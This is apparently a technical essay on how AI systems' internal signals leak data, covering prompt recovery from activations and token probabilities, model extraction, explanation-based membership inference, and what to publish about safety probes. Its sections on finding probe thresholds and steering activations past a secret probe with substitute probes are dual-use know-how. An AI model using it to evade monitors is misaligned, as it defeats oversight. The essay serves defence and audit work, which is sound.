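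Exact recovery in Słowikowski and Majewski's attack rose from 66.9% to 97.5% when the attacker checked a longer list of candidate tokens at each position and was allowed twice as many search steps. In their abstract, they attribute the gain to the longer list, but recovery was already about 84% with the extra steps and the original list, so the steps account for roughly 17 of the 30.6 points. The samples also differed, with 450 prompts in the first setting and 200 in the second. On a set of 100 prompts that both methods attempted, Nikolaou and colleagues' method recovered every prompt and was at least 27 times faster than Słowikowski and Majewski's.

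Ten-token prompts are also much easier to recover exactly than long ones. A 97.5% success rate corresponds to about 99.75% per token. At that rate, an attacker would recover only about 8% of 1,000-token prompts without an error. The errors in the rest would rarely hide much of the content, because most of Słowikowski and Majewski's mistakes were on common function words.

An attacker can also tell whether a recovery has failed without having the original text, by running the recovered text through the model and checking whether it reproduces the stolen activations. In Słowikowski and Majewski's tests, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger when the recovered prompt contained an error.

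### Token probabilities and the last layer

Token probabilities reveal more about activations than their number suggests. A model's logits come from multiplying its last activation h by a matrix with one row w per token. For any two tokens i and j,

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·h

Suppose three tokens have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the activation is (3, 1). The logits are 3, 1 and 0. Subtracting the third token's log probability from those of the other two gives 3 and 1, which is the activation. In general, someone with the weights can recover a last activation of 4,096 numbers from about 4,097 token probabilities, even if the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens. Without the weights, they get the numbers mixed together in an unknown but fixed way.

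Nazir and colleagues used this to compress the probabilities a model gives as it writes an answer, then trained a second model on 2 million examples to reconstruct the hidden prompt from the compressed probabilities. The attacker sees activations only at the end of the prompt and at each token of the answer, so recovery is less reliable than it would be with activations from every position of the prompt.

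In the paper's best-known result, an attack that used the model's probabilities recovered 60.5% of coding prompts exactly. An attack that used only the text of the model's answers recovered 16.9%, and the best earlier attack with probabilities recovered 8.2%. The difference of almost 44 points between the first two is a rough estimate of the added risk from exposing probabilities, although the attackers also used different methods. On a set of everyday conversations, the rates were 13.0% with probabilities and 1.2% with text.

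With the same settings, Nazir and colleagues recovered 56.7% of coding prompts from Llama 2 Chat but only 21.6% from the newer Llama 3 Instruct. They recovered less of the hidden instructions that companies give a model, with an F1 of 34–38%, or 44–51% after training on 50 examples of the same kind. For the version of Llama 2 without chat training, asking the model to repeat its prompt recovered 61.5% of coding prompts with the most successful wording, compared with 48.1% using probabilities.

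The relation between logits and activations can also reveal part of the model. In the three-token example, every set of logits has the form (first number, second number, 0), so they all lie in a plane. Someone who collected many sets would notice the plane and conclude that the activations have two numbers. The plane's position would also reveal the output matrix, up to the same unknown mixing.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues extracted the output matrices of two small commercial OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They also learned each model's width, which is the number of values in its activation vectors: 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. An output matrix is a small part of a model. In one the size of Llama-3-8B, it would hold about 524 million of the 8 billion weights. The matrix can't generate text by itself, but a developer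 may want to keep the model's width secret.

OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the extraction harder. Nazir and colleagues write that removing the logit bias setting would also block their attack, which relies on it. Some services have deprecated the setting, but others still offer it.

### What added noise costs

The obvious defence is to distort the activations before sharing them. Dong and colleagues measured how much this harms the model's performance using MMLU scores, where random guessing gives 25%. Qu and colleagues used perplexity, which rises as the generated text gets worse.

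| Defence | Effect on recovery | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues: set at least 70% of the activation's entries to zero at random | Recovered text still resembled the original | MMLU close to guessing |
| Dong and colleagues: noise of 0.01 on the input token vectors | Almost none | MMLU below 40% |
| Dong and colleagues: noise of 0.05 or more on the input token vectors | Recovery failed | MMLU close to guessing |
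| Qu and colleagues: noise of 0.1 on activations | 87.7% of tokens, down from 88.4% | Little change |
| Qu and colleagues: noise of 1 on activations | 79.5% of tokens | Perplexity rose to 14.2 |
| Qu and colleagues: round activations to 4 bits | Accuracy fell sharply | Perplexity rose to 28.3 |

None of these settings protected the prompt and kept the model useful. Rounding activations to 8 bits left recovery highly accurate as well.

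Dong and colleagues also tested differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to limit how much a released activation can reveal about the prompt. The limit is set by a number ε: no prompt can be more than e^ε times as likely as another to produce a given activation. At ε = 1 that factor is 2.7, which is strong protection. At ε = 5,000 the model lost only a little accuracy, but the attack remained fully effective. The factor at that setting has more than 2,000 digits, so the guarantee has no practical value. The test shows that the model couldn't tolerate enough noise for meaningful protection, not that differential privacy fails when ε is small.

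The noise did defeat Dong and colleagues' other attack, which searches directly for a prompt with matching activations. An assessor who tried only that attack would have concluded that the defence worked.

In all these experiments, the blurred activations had to stay accurate enough for the rest of the model to finish the answer. A stored copy that a developer uses only to train probes doesn't have to support that, so it could probably tolerate more noise. The developer would need to compare how quickly added noise raises the probe's error rates and how quickly it reduces text recovery.

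### How an explanation reveals a decision boundary

Explanations are a different kind of exposure. An attribution shows how much each part of an input affected a decision. A counterfactual describes a similar input that would have led to a different decision, such as "the loan would be granted if income were higher". Both reveal something about the decision boundary, the line between acceptance and refusal.

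Suppose a bank's model calculates an applicant's score as 0.002 × income − 60 and grants a loan if the score is at least zero, so the cut-off is an income of 30,000. An applicant with an income of 24,000 scores −12.

| What the bank returns | What the applicant learns |
|---|---|
| "Refused" | The cut-off is above 24,000 |
| A score of −12, and an attribution of 0.002 per unit of income | The cut-off is 24,000 + 12/0.002 = 30,000 |
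| "The loan would be granted if your income were 30,000" | The cut-off is 30,000 |

If a system answers only yes or no, finding its cut-off to the nearest 100 in a range from 0 to 100,000 would take about ten applications. A counterfactual, or a score with an attribution, reveals the cut-off after one application.

Explanations save an attacker more work when a model has many inputs, as real models do. Aïvodji and colleagues showed this for counterfactual explanations in 2020, using 1,000 queries to build a copy that agreed with the original model on about 93% of cases in a census dataset. Their attacker knew how each input was distributed but not how the inputs were related. Later attacks recovered some decision trees exactly.

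An explanation can also reveal the input it explains, which is a serious problem if someone other than the customer sees it. For a simple model like the bank's, one common type of attribution is the weight times the difference between the customer's value and the average. If the weight on income is 0.002 and the average income is 32,000, a customer who earns 24,000 gets an attribution of 0.002 × (24,000 − 32,000) = −16. Anyone who knows the weight and the average can work backwards from −16 to 24,000, so a letter that includes this attribution can reveal the customer's income even if it doesn't state it.

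### Finding out who was in the training data

Explanations can also help with membership inference, which means determining whether a particular record was in the training data. A model is often more confident about records it was trained on, so small changes to them hardly affect its output, and their attributions tend to be small and uniform. In 2019, Shokri and colleagues used this difference to identify training records. Attributions based on gradients, which measure the output's sensitivity to each input, leaked the most in their tests, but the amount depended heavily on the dataset and on how closely the model had fitted its training data.

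The most recent survey is by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"). They compare 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and sort them by how the attacker gets the explanation:

- the service returns it for the attacker's own query
- the attacker calculates one from ordinary predictions
- someone shares, leaks or steals another person's explanation
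- the attacker has inside access to the model or its training
- the developer publishes a simplified model that explains the original.

Limiting the number of queries doesn't protect against an attacker who has stolen an explanation, and switching off explanations doesn't stop an attacker from calculating substitutes. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works.

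Leakage is the risk that exposure adds, but many studies don't isolate it. In one attack on image classifiers, membership inference reached an AUC of 91.5–93.1% with explanations. But a version of the attack without explanations also did much better than older methods, so the explanations account for only part of the improvement.

Average scores can hide a serious leak. In one study of loan data, an attacker who used counterfactuals could identify 5.13% of training records while mislabeling 1% of other records as training records. Among 1,000 training records and 1,000 others, that means about 51 correct identifications and 10 false ones. Overall accuracy would be 52%, barely better than guessing, yet about five in six of the attacker's identifications would be correct. An assessor should therefore report how many training records an attacker can identify at a very low false positive rate.

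Some newer defences look promising. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods on image classifiers. With default settings, the methods leaked up to 74.9% more membership information than earlier work had found, because the attack was stronger. Adding carefully scaled noise, capping extreme values and hiding some attributions reduced the leakage by 46.5–95%, while the explanations lost less than 3.3% of their usefulness on average. This is a much better trade-off than anyone achieved by adding noise to activations, probably because an explanation only has to inform a person and doesn't feed into later layers.

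A defence against membership inference may do little against copying. In another study that Oksuz and colleagues describe, simple changes to the explanations changed a copied model's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Counterfactuals generated with differential privacy did make copying harder.

All 25 studies attacked models that classify tables, images, graphs or sensor readings, so their success rates are weak evidence about language models. A language model's closest equivalent to the explanations in these studies is a feature dashboard, which may reveal more than an explanation of a loan decision does. Someone who has the SAE and the strength of every active feature can rebuild an approximation of the activation. With 100 active features from a dictionary of 131,072, the feature readings for each token would take up about 3,300 bits, while the token itself needs only about 17.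 How much text an attacker could recover depends on how accurately the SAE reconstructs activations, and a developer can test this on its own prompts before opening the dashboard.

### Handling stored activations

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that stored activations should be subject to the same data-protection duties as the prompts that produced them. Hamburg's data protection commissioner has argued that a model's weights are not personal data. That argument concerns training data, and Nikolaou and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover activations computed from a user's prompt. Their position is a sensible basis for a developer's own rules, though it is a technical argument and not a legal ruling.

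The simplest precaution is to store less. A 1,000-token prompt takes up about 5 kilobytes as text, but its activations take up about 8 megabytes at one layer, with 4,096 numbers per token, and 262 megabytes across all 32 layers. A developer who keeps the text can recalculate activations when needed, as Cunningham and colleagues did, which saves space and leaves only one sensitive copy to protect. A developer who needs only a record of alarms can keep one probe score per prompt. A 16-bit score holds less information than a single token, so nobody could recover a prompt from it.

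Activations should have the same deletion date as the prompt. Copies are easy to miss because they can end up in probe training sets, backups and the caches that speed up long conversations. Each copy needs a label that links it to its prompt, or a customer who deletes a conversation will leave a readable version behind. Removing the customer's name from the record isn't enough if the name also appears in the prompt. Short retention also limits how much an attacker can steal now and keep until recovery methods improve.

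Encryption protects activations on a stolen disk or in an intercepted transfer, but not from people who hold the key. Ordinary systems also have to decrypt activations before using them. Homomorphic encryption would allow calculations on encrypted data, but Dong and colleagues and Qu and colleagues consider it far too slow for large language models. Dong and colleagues instead recommend confidential computing, in which the processor protects data from the machine's operator while working on it. Some commercial chips already support this.

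Reading activations should require the same approval as reading prompts, and the developer should record each access. This applies to outside assessors too. One attacker that Dong and colleagues consider is an auditor who has permission to inspect activations for safety and secretly keeps a copy. An auditor who only needs to test a probe can run it on the developer's machines and take away only the scores.

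A developer that believes a kind of log is less sensitive than text should test this by trying to recover a sample of its own prompts from the log. The test should use the strongest current attack and count recovered names, numbers and other private details separately from common words. The developer should also compare the results with guesses made without the log, because a language model can often fill in ordinary phrases by itself. It should protect the log as it protects the prompts unless the log adds almost nothing to those guesses.

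## Deciding which internal signals to publish, restrict or withhold

Publishing details of a monitor can help attackers, while hiding them makes it harder for outsiders to find its faults. Cryptographers faced the same choice and mostly chose openness. Their reasoning applies only partly to activation monitors, because a monitor has nothing that works as well as a cryptographic key.

### Looking for the key

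In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even after the enemy learns how it works. Engineers now state Kerckhoffs's principle more generally, as the rule that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A good key is a random number, so nobody can work it out from public information. There are too many possible keys to try them all, and an attacker can't tell when a guess is close. The owner can also replace the key quickly after a leak.

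No part of a probe has all these properties. The threshold is a single number, and an attacker who sees both scores and alarms can find it among 1,000 possible values in about ten requests. Most attackers don't need to know it, because lowering the score helps them whatever the threshold is.

The training data is more worth keeping secret because it shows which attacks the developer had thought of. Privacy is another reason to withhold it, because the harmless examples that Kramár and colleagues used include user traffic with personal details removed. But an attacker can collect similar examples, and a developer can't quickly replace thousands of labelled ones after a leak.

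The training data and the model's activations determine the probe's weights. The main source of randomness is the starting point of training, which makes little difference to a linear probe because its training loss normally has a single minimum. Non-linear probes vary more, but Kramár and colleagues did not test whether that variation would confuse an attacker.

For a closed model, the model's weights are the closest thing to a secret key. Someone who has a linear probe's weights and bias can't calculate its score without computing the model's activations, so most outsiders could do little with a leaked probe alone. But the model's weights are a poor key, because replacing them means training and testing another model.

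Under Kerckhoffs's principle, testers should assume that attackers know how a system works, but developers don't have to publish that information. A strict test would give attackers the probe's weights, threshold and training data, then count how often they succeed. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected would probably do badly, since it already missed 42.46% of story rewrites produced without feedback from it.

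If a monitor can't withstand an informed attacker, the best argument for secrecy is that hiding the monitor at least slows attacks, which gives staff time to notice and close abusive accounts. But nobody outside the company can check how long the delay lasts, and the developer may overestimate it.

Experience strongly supports openness, because outsiders find faults that a system's designers missed. In cryptography, publishing a fault usually leads to a fix. But nobody has a reliable fix for probes that fail against adaptive attackers, so publishing a working attack may help attackers for longer than in cryptography. A developer can deal with this by sharing such attacks privately with other developers and publishing only the error rates.

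### When the model's weights are public

Once the model's weights are public, only the probe remains secret, and an attacker can train a substitute for it. How well the substitute works depends on the angle between its weights and the original probe's.

Suppose the secret probe has the weights (−1, 2) and bias −1 from the two-number example, and the attacker's substitute probe has the weights (−2, 1), at an angle of about 37 degrees to the secret weights. The break-in request has the activation (6, 4), which gives a score of +1 on the secret probe. An attacker who knew the secret weights could bring that score to 0 by moving the activation a distance of 0.45. An attacker who knows only the substitute's weights can do the same by moving the activation directly against them a distance of 0.56, which is only 25% farther. This ends at (6.5, 3.75), where the secret score is −6.5 + 7.5 − 1 = 0.

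The required push grows by a factor of 1/cos θ, where θ is the angle between the substitute probe and the secret one. At 60 degrees the push doubles, and at 90 degrees the substitute is useless. Yocam and colleagues found that separately trained probes overlap more than chance would produce, so secrecy protects a probe less than it would if the probes were unrelated. Real attackers also have to find a text that produces the push, which makes both attacks harder.

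A closed model has only partial protection from this. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reports that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on an open model. Those attacks targeted the models' refusals, and attacks on probes may transfer less well.

### Changing the probe regularly

A developer could replace its probe every month, as companies replace passwords. This helps only if the new probe fails on different inputs. The earlier formula for two monitors that each miss a share m of attacks, with a correlation r between their misses, also applies to two versions of one probe. Dividing it by m gives the share of the old probe's misses that also get past the new one:

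share that still works = m + r × (1 − m)

If m is 10%, an attacker with 100 working prompts keeps about 10 when r is 0, 55 when r is 0.5, and 91 when r is 0.9. Retraining a linear probe on the same data will probably leave r close to 1. Reading a different layer, collecting new training data or changing the design is more likely to lower r. The developer can measure the share of attacks that still work by running those that beat the old probe through the new one. If most still work, the change has required a full round of testing for almost no benefit.

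### The debate about publishing interpretability research

Interpretability researchers have debated whether to publish their work, mainly out of concern that it would help companies build more capable models. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) set out both sides in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* Publishing lets more people build on the work, brings newcomers into the field and exposes mistakes. But a better understanding of models makes it easier to improve them. Two papers on more capable designs had cited Anthropic's work on induction heads, a mechanism that helps models continue repeated patterns, as a core motivation.

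Hobbhahn and Chan recommend deciding case by case how widely to share a finding. They would show findings with a high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people first, and release low-risk work through forums, preprint servers and conferences. They urge caution because nobody can take back a publication, and because a few findings have most of the impact, so five harmless publications are weak evidence that a major one will be harmless.

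Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought choosing what to research mattered more than choosing what to publish, and he opposed secrecy because the field still had so much to learn. Stephen Casper suggested that work too risky to publish may often be better left undone. Nate Soares wanted a large community whose members shared findings freely with each other and promised not to use them to advance capabilities. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he mostly wanted to keep people open to the idea that publishing involves a trade-off.

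In the comments on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, James Payor argued that even Anthropic's admired work on transformer circuits had probably done harm, because it inspired attempts to improve on the transformer. Another commenter quoted the blogger 1a3orn, who compares interpretability tools with cars and software libraries, which their users improved through thousands of small changes. If interpretability progresses this way, with many users improving shared tools, secrecy hinders it a great deal, whereas it does little harm if one brilliant insight will solve the problem.

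Neither side of the debate had much evidence. The debate arose partly from H3, a proposed alternative to attention that some researchers saw as a capability advance resulting from interpretability. Chan later wrote in a comment on *Interpretability externalities case study* that the H3 paper shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction.

Hobbhahn and Chan describe a risk they call "leaking the alignment test set". If developers can train against a published test for deception, their models may learn to pass it without becoming honest. Hobbhahn and Chan rank this risk well below that of advancing capabilities, but for a team running a monitor it should come first. They consider probing relatively safe to publish, but that view concerns the method, not the weights and test prompts of a monitor in use.

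A developer can publish how its probes work without publishing the scores they produce. Kramár and colleagues published their probe designs and error rates, including the bad ones, and pseudocode for two designs found by an automated search. Other developers can copy the designs and avoid the same mistakes, while an attacker learns much less from this information than from the actual scores.

### What public sparse autoencoders have given defenders

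Google DeepMind's release of Gemma Scope is a useful test of openness because it let outsiders study SAE features in Gemma 2 without training hundreds of SAEs themselves. Li and colleagues used it for their one-token attacks and published their code. They point out that most earlier evaluations assumed a cooperative setting, in which the person explaining the model and the person using the explanation want the same thing. Misuse monitoring has to work even when those two people have different goals.

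Their warning might have taken much longer to appear if Google alone had been able to run the tests. Attackers gained less from the release, because Gemma 2's weights were already public and they could have trained their own SAEs. The release mainly saved them computing costs. Attackers would gain more if a developer used a published SAE as its actual monitor, because they could then practise on an exact copy.

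Google DeepMind has since released Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 models. It adds transcoders, which use sparse features to approximate the computation in part of a layer. Li and colleagues expect transcoders to have the same weakness as SAEs but did not test them. Defenders can now use the released transcoders to test this.

### Why auditors ask for more than text

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who see only a model's text can miss serious problems. They list which methods each level of access allows.

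| Access | Methods it allows |
|---|---|
| Text only (black-box) | Test questions, hand-written attacks, attacks developed on other models |
| Token probabilities (one kind of grey-box) | The same, plus attacks guided by the probabilities |
| "De facto white-box" | The same, plus attacks using gradients, changes to activations, interpretability and fine-tuning, all without copying the weights |
| White-box | All of the above, with the ability to copy the weights |
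| Records of development ("outside-the-box") | Checks of training data, source code and the developer's own tests |

A text-only auditor can prove that a failure exists by finding an input that causes it, but can't test every input to prove that none exists. Access to the model's internals can provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. If no classifier could tell a user's politics from the model's activations, that would be better evidence against this kind of flattery than a collection of neutral answers. An auditor would have to try several kinds of classifier, though, because the Othello experiments showed that researchers can fail to read something an activation does contain.

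*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on text-only access, which it treats as the minimum for an informative audit. It points out that this access carries fewer risks than stronger access, works for any kind of model and shows how the system behaves. It leaves open when an auditor needs more. Auditing an activation monitor clearly requires more, because an auditor who sees only a refusal can't tell whether the model or the monitor produced it, and so can't measure how many attacks the monitor misses.

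To limit leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could write their tests on a mock version of the model and send them to the developer to run on the real one. They also suggest an interface that runs an auditor's calculations without releasing the weights, though designing one is difficult. Sharing a few weights is probably harmless, but sharing the products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct part of the model. They therefore propose a procedure for settling disputes over individual requests.

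Auditors given full access could work in a secure room at the developer's offices. There is a precedent in nuclear inspection, where more than 300 international inspectors visit facilities in person. Contracts and conflict-of-interest rules like those in financial auditing would add legal protection. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may pose a greater risk than auditors for some leaks, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

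### What outside evaluators have received

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic explained that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators would see it and publish their conclusions. In November, OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

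| Evaluator | Access or task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI approves which employees they can speak to and may withhold information |
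| METR at OpenAI | Samples from versions of a model saved during one large training run, with training and monitoring records | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of model internals during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site reviewing alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |

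The terms at Anthropic are closer to the September promise. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction. But the ban on seeing the model's architecture could restrict work on internal signals, because the length of an activation vector is part of the architecture. An interface that runs probes and returns only their scores would avoid this problem, but it would limit which questions METR could ask.

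OpenAI's programme drew more criticism. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, who objected that no evaluator could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Each is reasonable in some cases, but together OpenAI could use them to withhold almost any internal signal.

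Sampling from a saved model gives METR only text under Casper and colleagues' classification, but the training records give it much more. Goodfire has the clearest mandate to read activations, but its work is the least like an audit. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's work looks a lot like contracting for OpenAI, though he welcomes the extra help with interpretability.

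Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This term is worth copying because it lets readers tell whether Apollo found no problem or was unable to look for one.

### Ways to limit a signal

Between publishing a signal and hiding it, a developer has several other options. Each costs honest users something and stops only some attackers.

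| Control | What honest users lose | Attacker it stops | Attacker who can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | All benefit from the signal | Someone who needs the signal and has no substitute | Someone who can train a similar probe on open weights |
| Coarse labels | Differences within each level | Someone improving an input in small steps | Someone who starts close to a boundary between levels |
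| Rounding | Little, if the score is imprecise anyway | Someone following tiny changes in the score | Someone who can push scores across a rounding boundary |
| Delay | The chance to act on the signal straight away | Someone who needs many rounds of feedback | Someone who tests many inputs in each round |
| Query limits | Heavy but legitimate use | Someone searching from one account | Someone with many accounts, or with stolen activations |
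| Vetted access | Access for newcomers and small organisations | Anonymous outsiders | An approved user who leaks, or a thief with an approved account |
| Secure rooms | Time, travel and the auditor's usual tools | Someone who wants to copy weights or activations | Someone who remembers what they learned |

Attackers can recover some of the detail that rounding removes from risk scores. Suppose a service rounds scores to the nearest tenth, and an attacker's new wording lowers the score from 0.74 to 0.71. The service shows 0.7 for both. If the attacker then adds a sentence that raises either score by 0.02, the service shows 0.8 for the old wording and 0.7 for the new one, so the attacker learns that the new wording scores lower. Added text rarely has such a consistent effect, so in practice the attacker needs extra queries. Rounding therefore works better with a query limit.

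Delaying scores also works better with a limit on submissions. If scores arrive once a day, a search that needs 40 rounds takes 40 days. But an attacker who can submit 1,000 versions a day may need only a few rounds. A limit of 20 versions a day greatly reduces what the attacker gains from testing them together.

Vetted access and secure rooms suit signals that few people need, such as raw activations. They are impractical for warnings meant for every user, so for those the provider mainly has to decide how much detail to show.

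### A hallucination-risk score beside each answer

A provider deciding whether to show users how likely each answer is to be false could show nothing, a label of "low", "medium" or "high", or a decimal score such as 0.274. The three-level label carries at most 1.6 bits per answer, compared with about 10 for a score with 1,000 levels, but the provider also needs to know what users and attackers do with the information.

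The provider should first ask who could be harmed. The person who asks a question usually reads the answer, and has no reason to deceive themselves. An attack that deceives the reader therefore needs a reader other than the attacker, such as someone who opens a shared conversation or whose model reads a document the attacker has planted. If the service gives attackers no way to reach other readers, this attack matters little, and the choice of which signals to publish depends mostly on what helps users.

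If it does, the provider can run two experiments. In one, it shows each group of users a different display and counts how many false answers they accept and how many true answers they reject. In the other, attackers with the same number of queries try to get another person to accept a chosen falsehood. The difference in their success between displays is the added risk from exposure. The numbers below are invented. They assume that each million answers includes 50,000 ordinary false ones, and that attackers make another 1,000 attempts.

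| What users see | Ordinary false answers accepted | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 40,000 | 200 |
| Three-level label | 30,000 | 240 |
| Decimal score | 29,000 | 350 |

The label prevents 10,000 mistakes but lets 40 more attacks succeed, so it is worth showing unless a successful attack does more than 250 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. Replacing the label with a decimal score prevents another 1,000 mistakes but lets another 110 attacks succeed, so it is worthwhile only if an attack does less than about nine times as much harm as a mistake. That might be true for a service that helps with trivia quizzes, but it is much less likely for one that gives medical or financial advice, where an attacker can choose the most damaging falsehood.

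The advantage of the decimal score is also much harder to establish. To show reliably that the label reduces the share of false answers accepted from 80% to 60%, the provider needs about 80 false answers per group. To show that the decimal score reduces it further, from 60% to 58%, it needs about 9,500. Detecting the rise in attackers' success from 24% to 35% takes about 270 attack attempts per group. A provider with a modest testing budget could therefore confirm the extra risk of decimals but not their extra benefit, in which case it should choose the label.

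A decimal score also has to mean what users think it means. About one in five answers that score close to 0.20 should be false, both overall and for each important subject and language. Suresh and colleagues' formula wouldn't justify three decimal places, because it placed summaries on the wrong side of the median 27% of the time.

Showing no score is the right choice if the label fails in the first experiment. It could fail because users treat "low" as a guarantee, stop checking and accept more false answers than before, or because they start rejecting many true ones. A detector that works on general knowledge but fails on questions about a supplied document could easily have this effect in a service that handles mostly documents.

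If the provider shows a label, it should use a separate probe for its internal alarms, because otherwise attackers can use the label to practise evading the alarm. The two probes will still share some weaknesses, so the provider has to check how many answers altered to get a "low" label also get past the internal probe. It can replace the label with a decimal score later if the evidence improves. Switching from a score back to a label is harder, because attackers will keep any low-scoring wordings they found while the score was visible.
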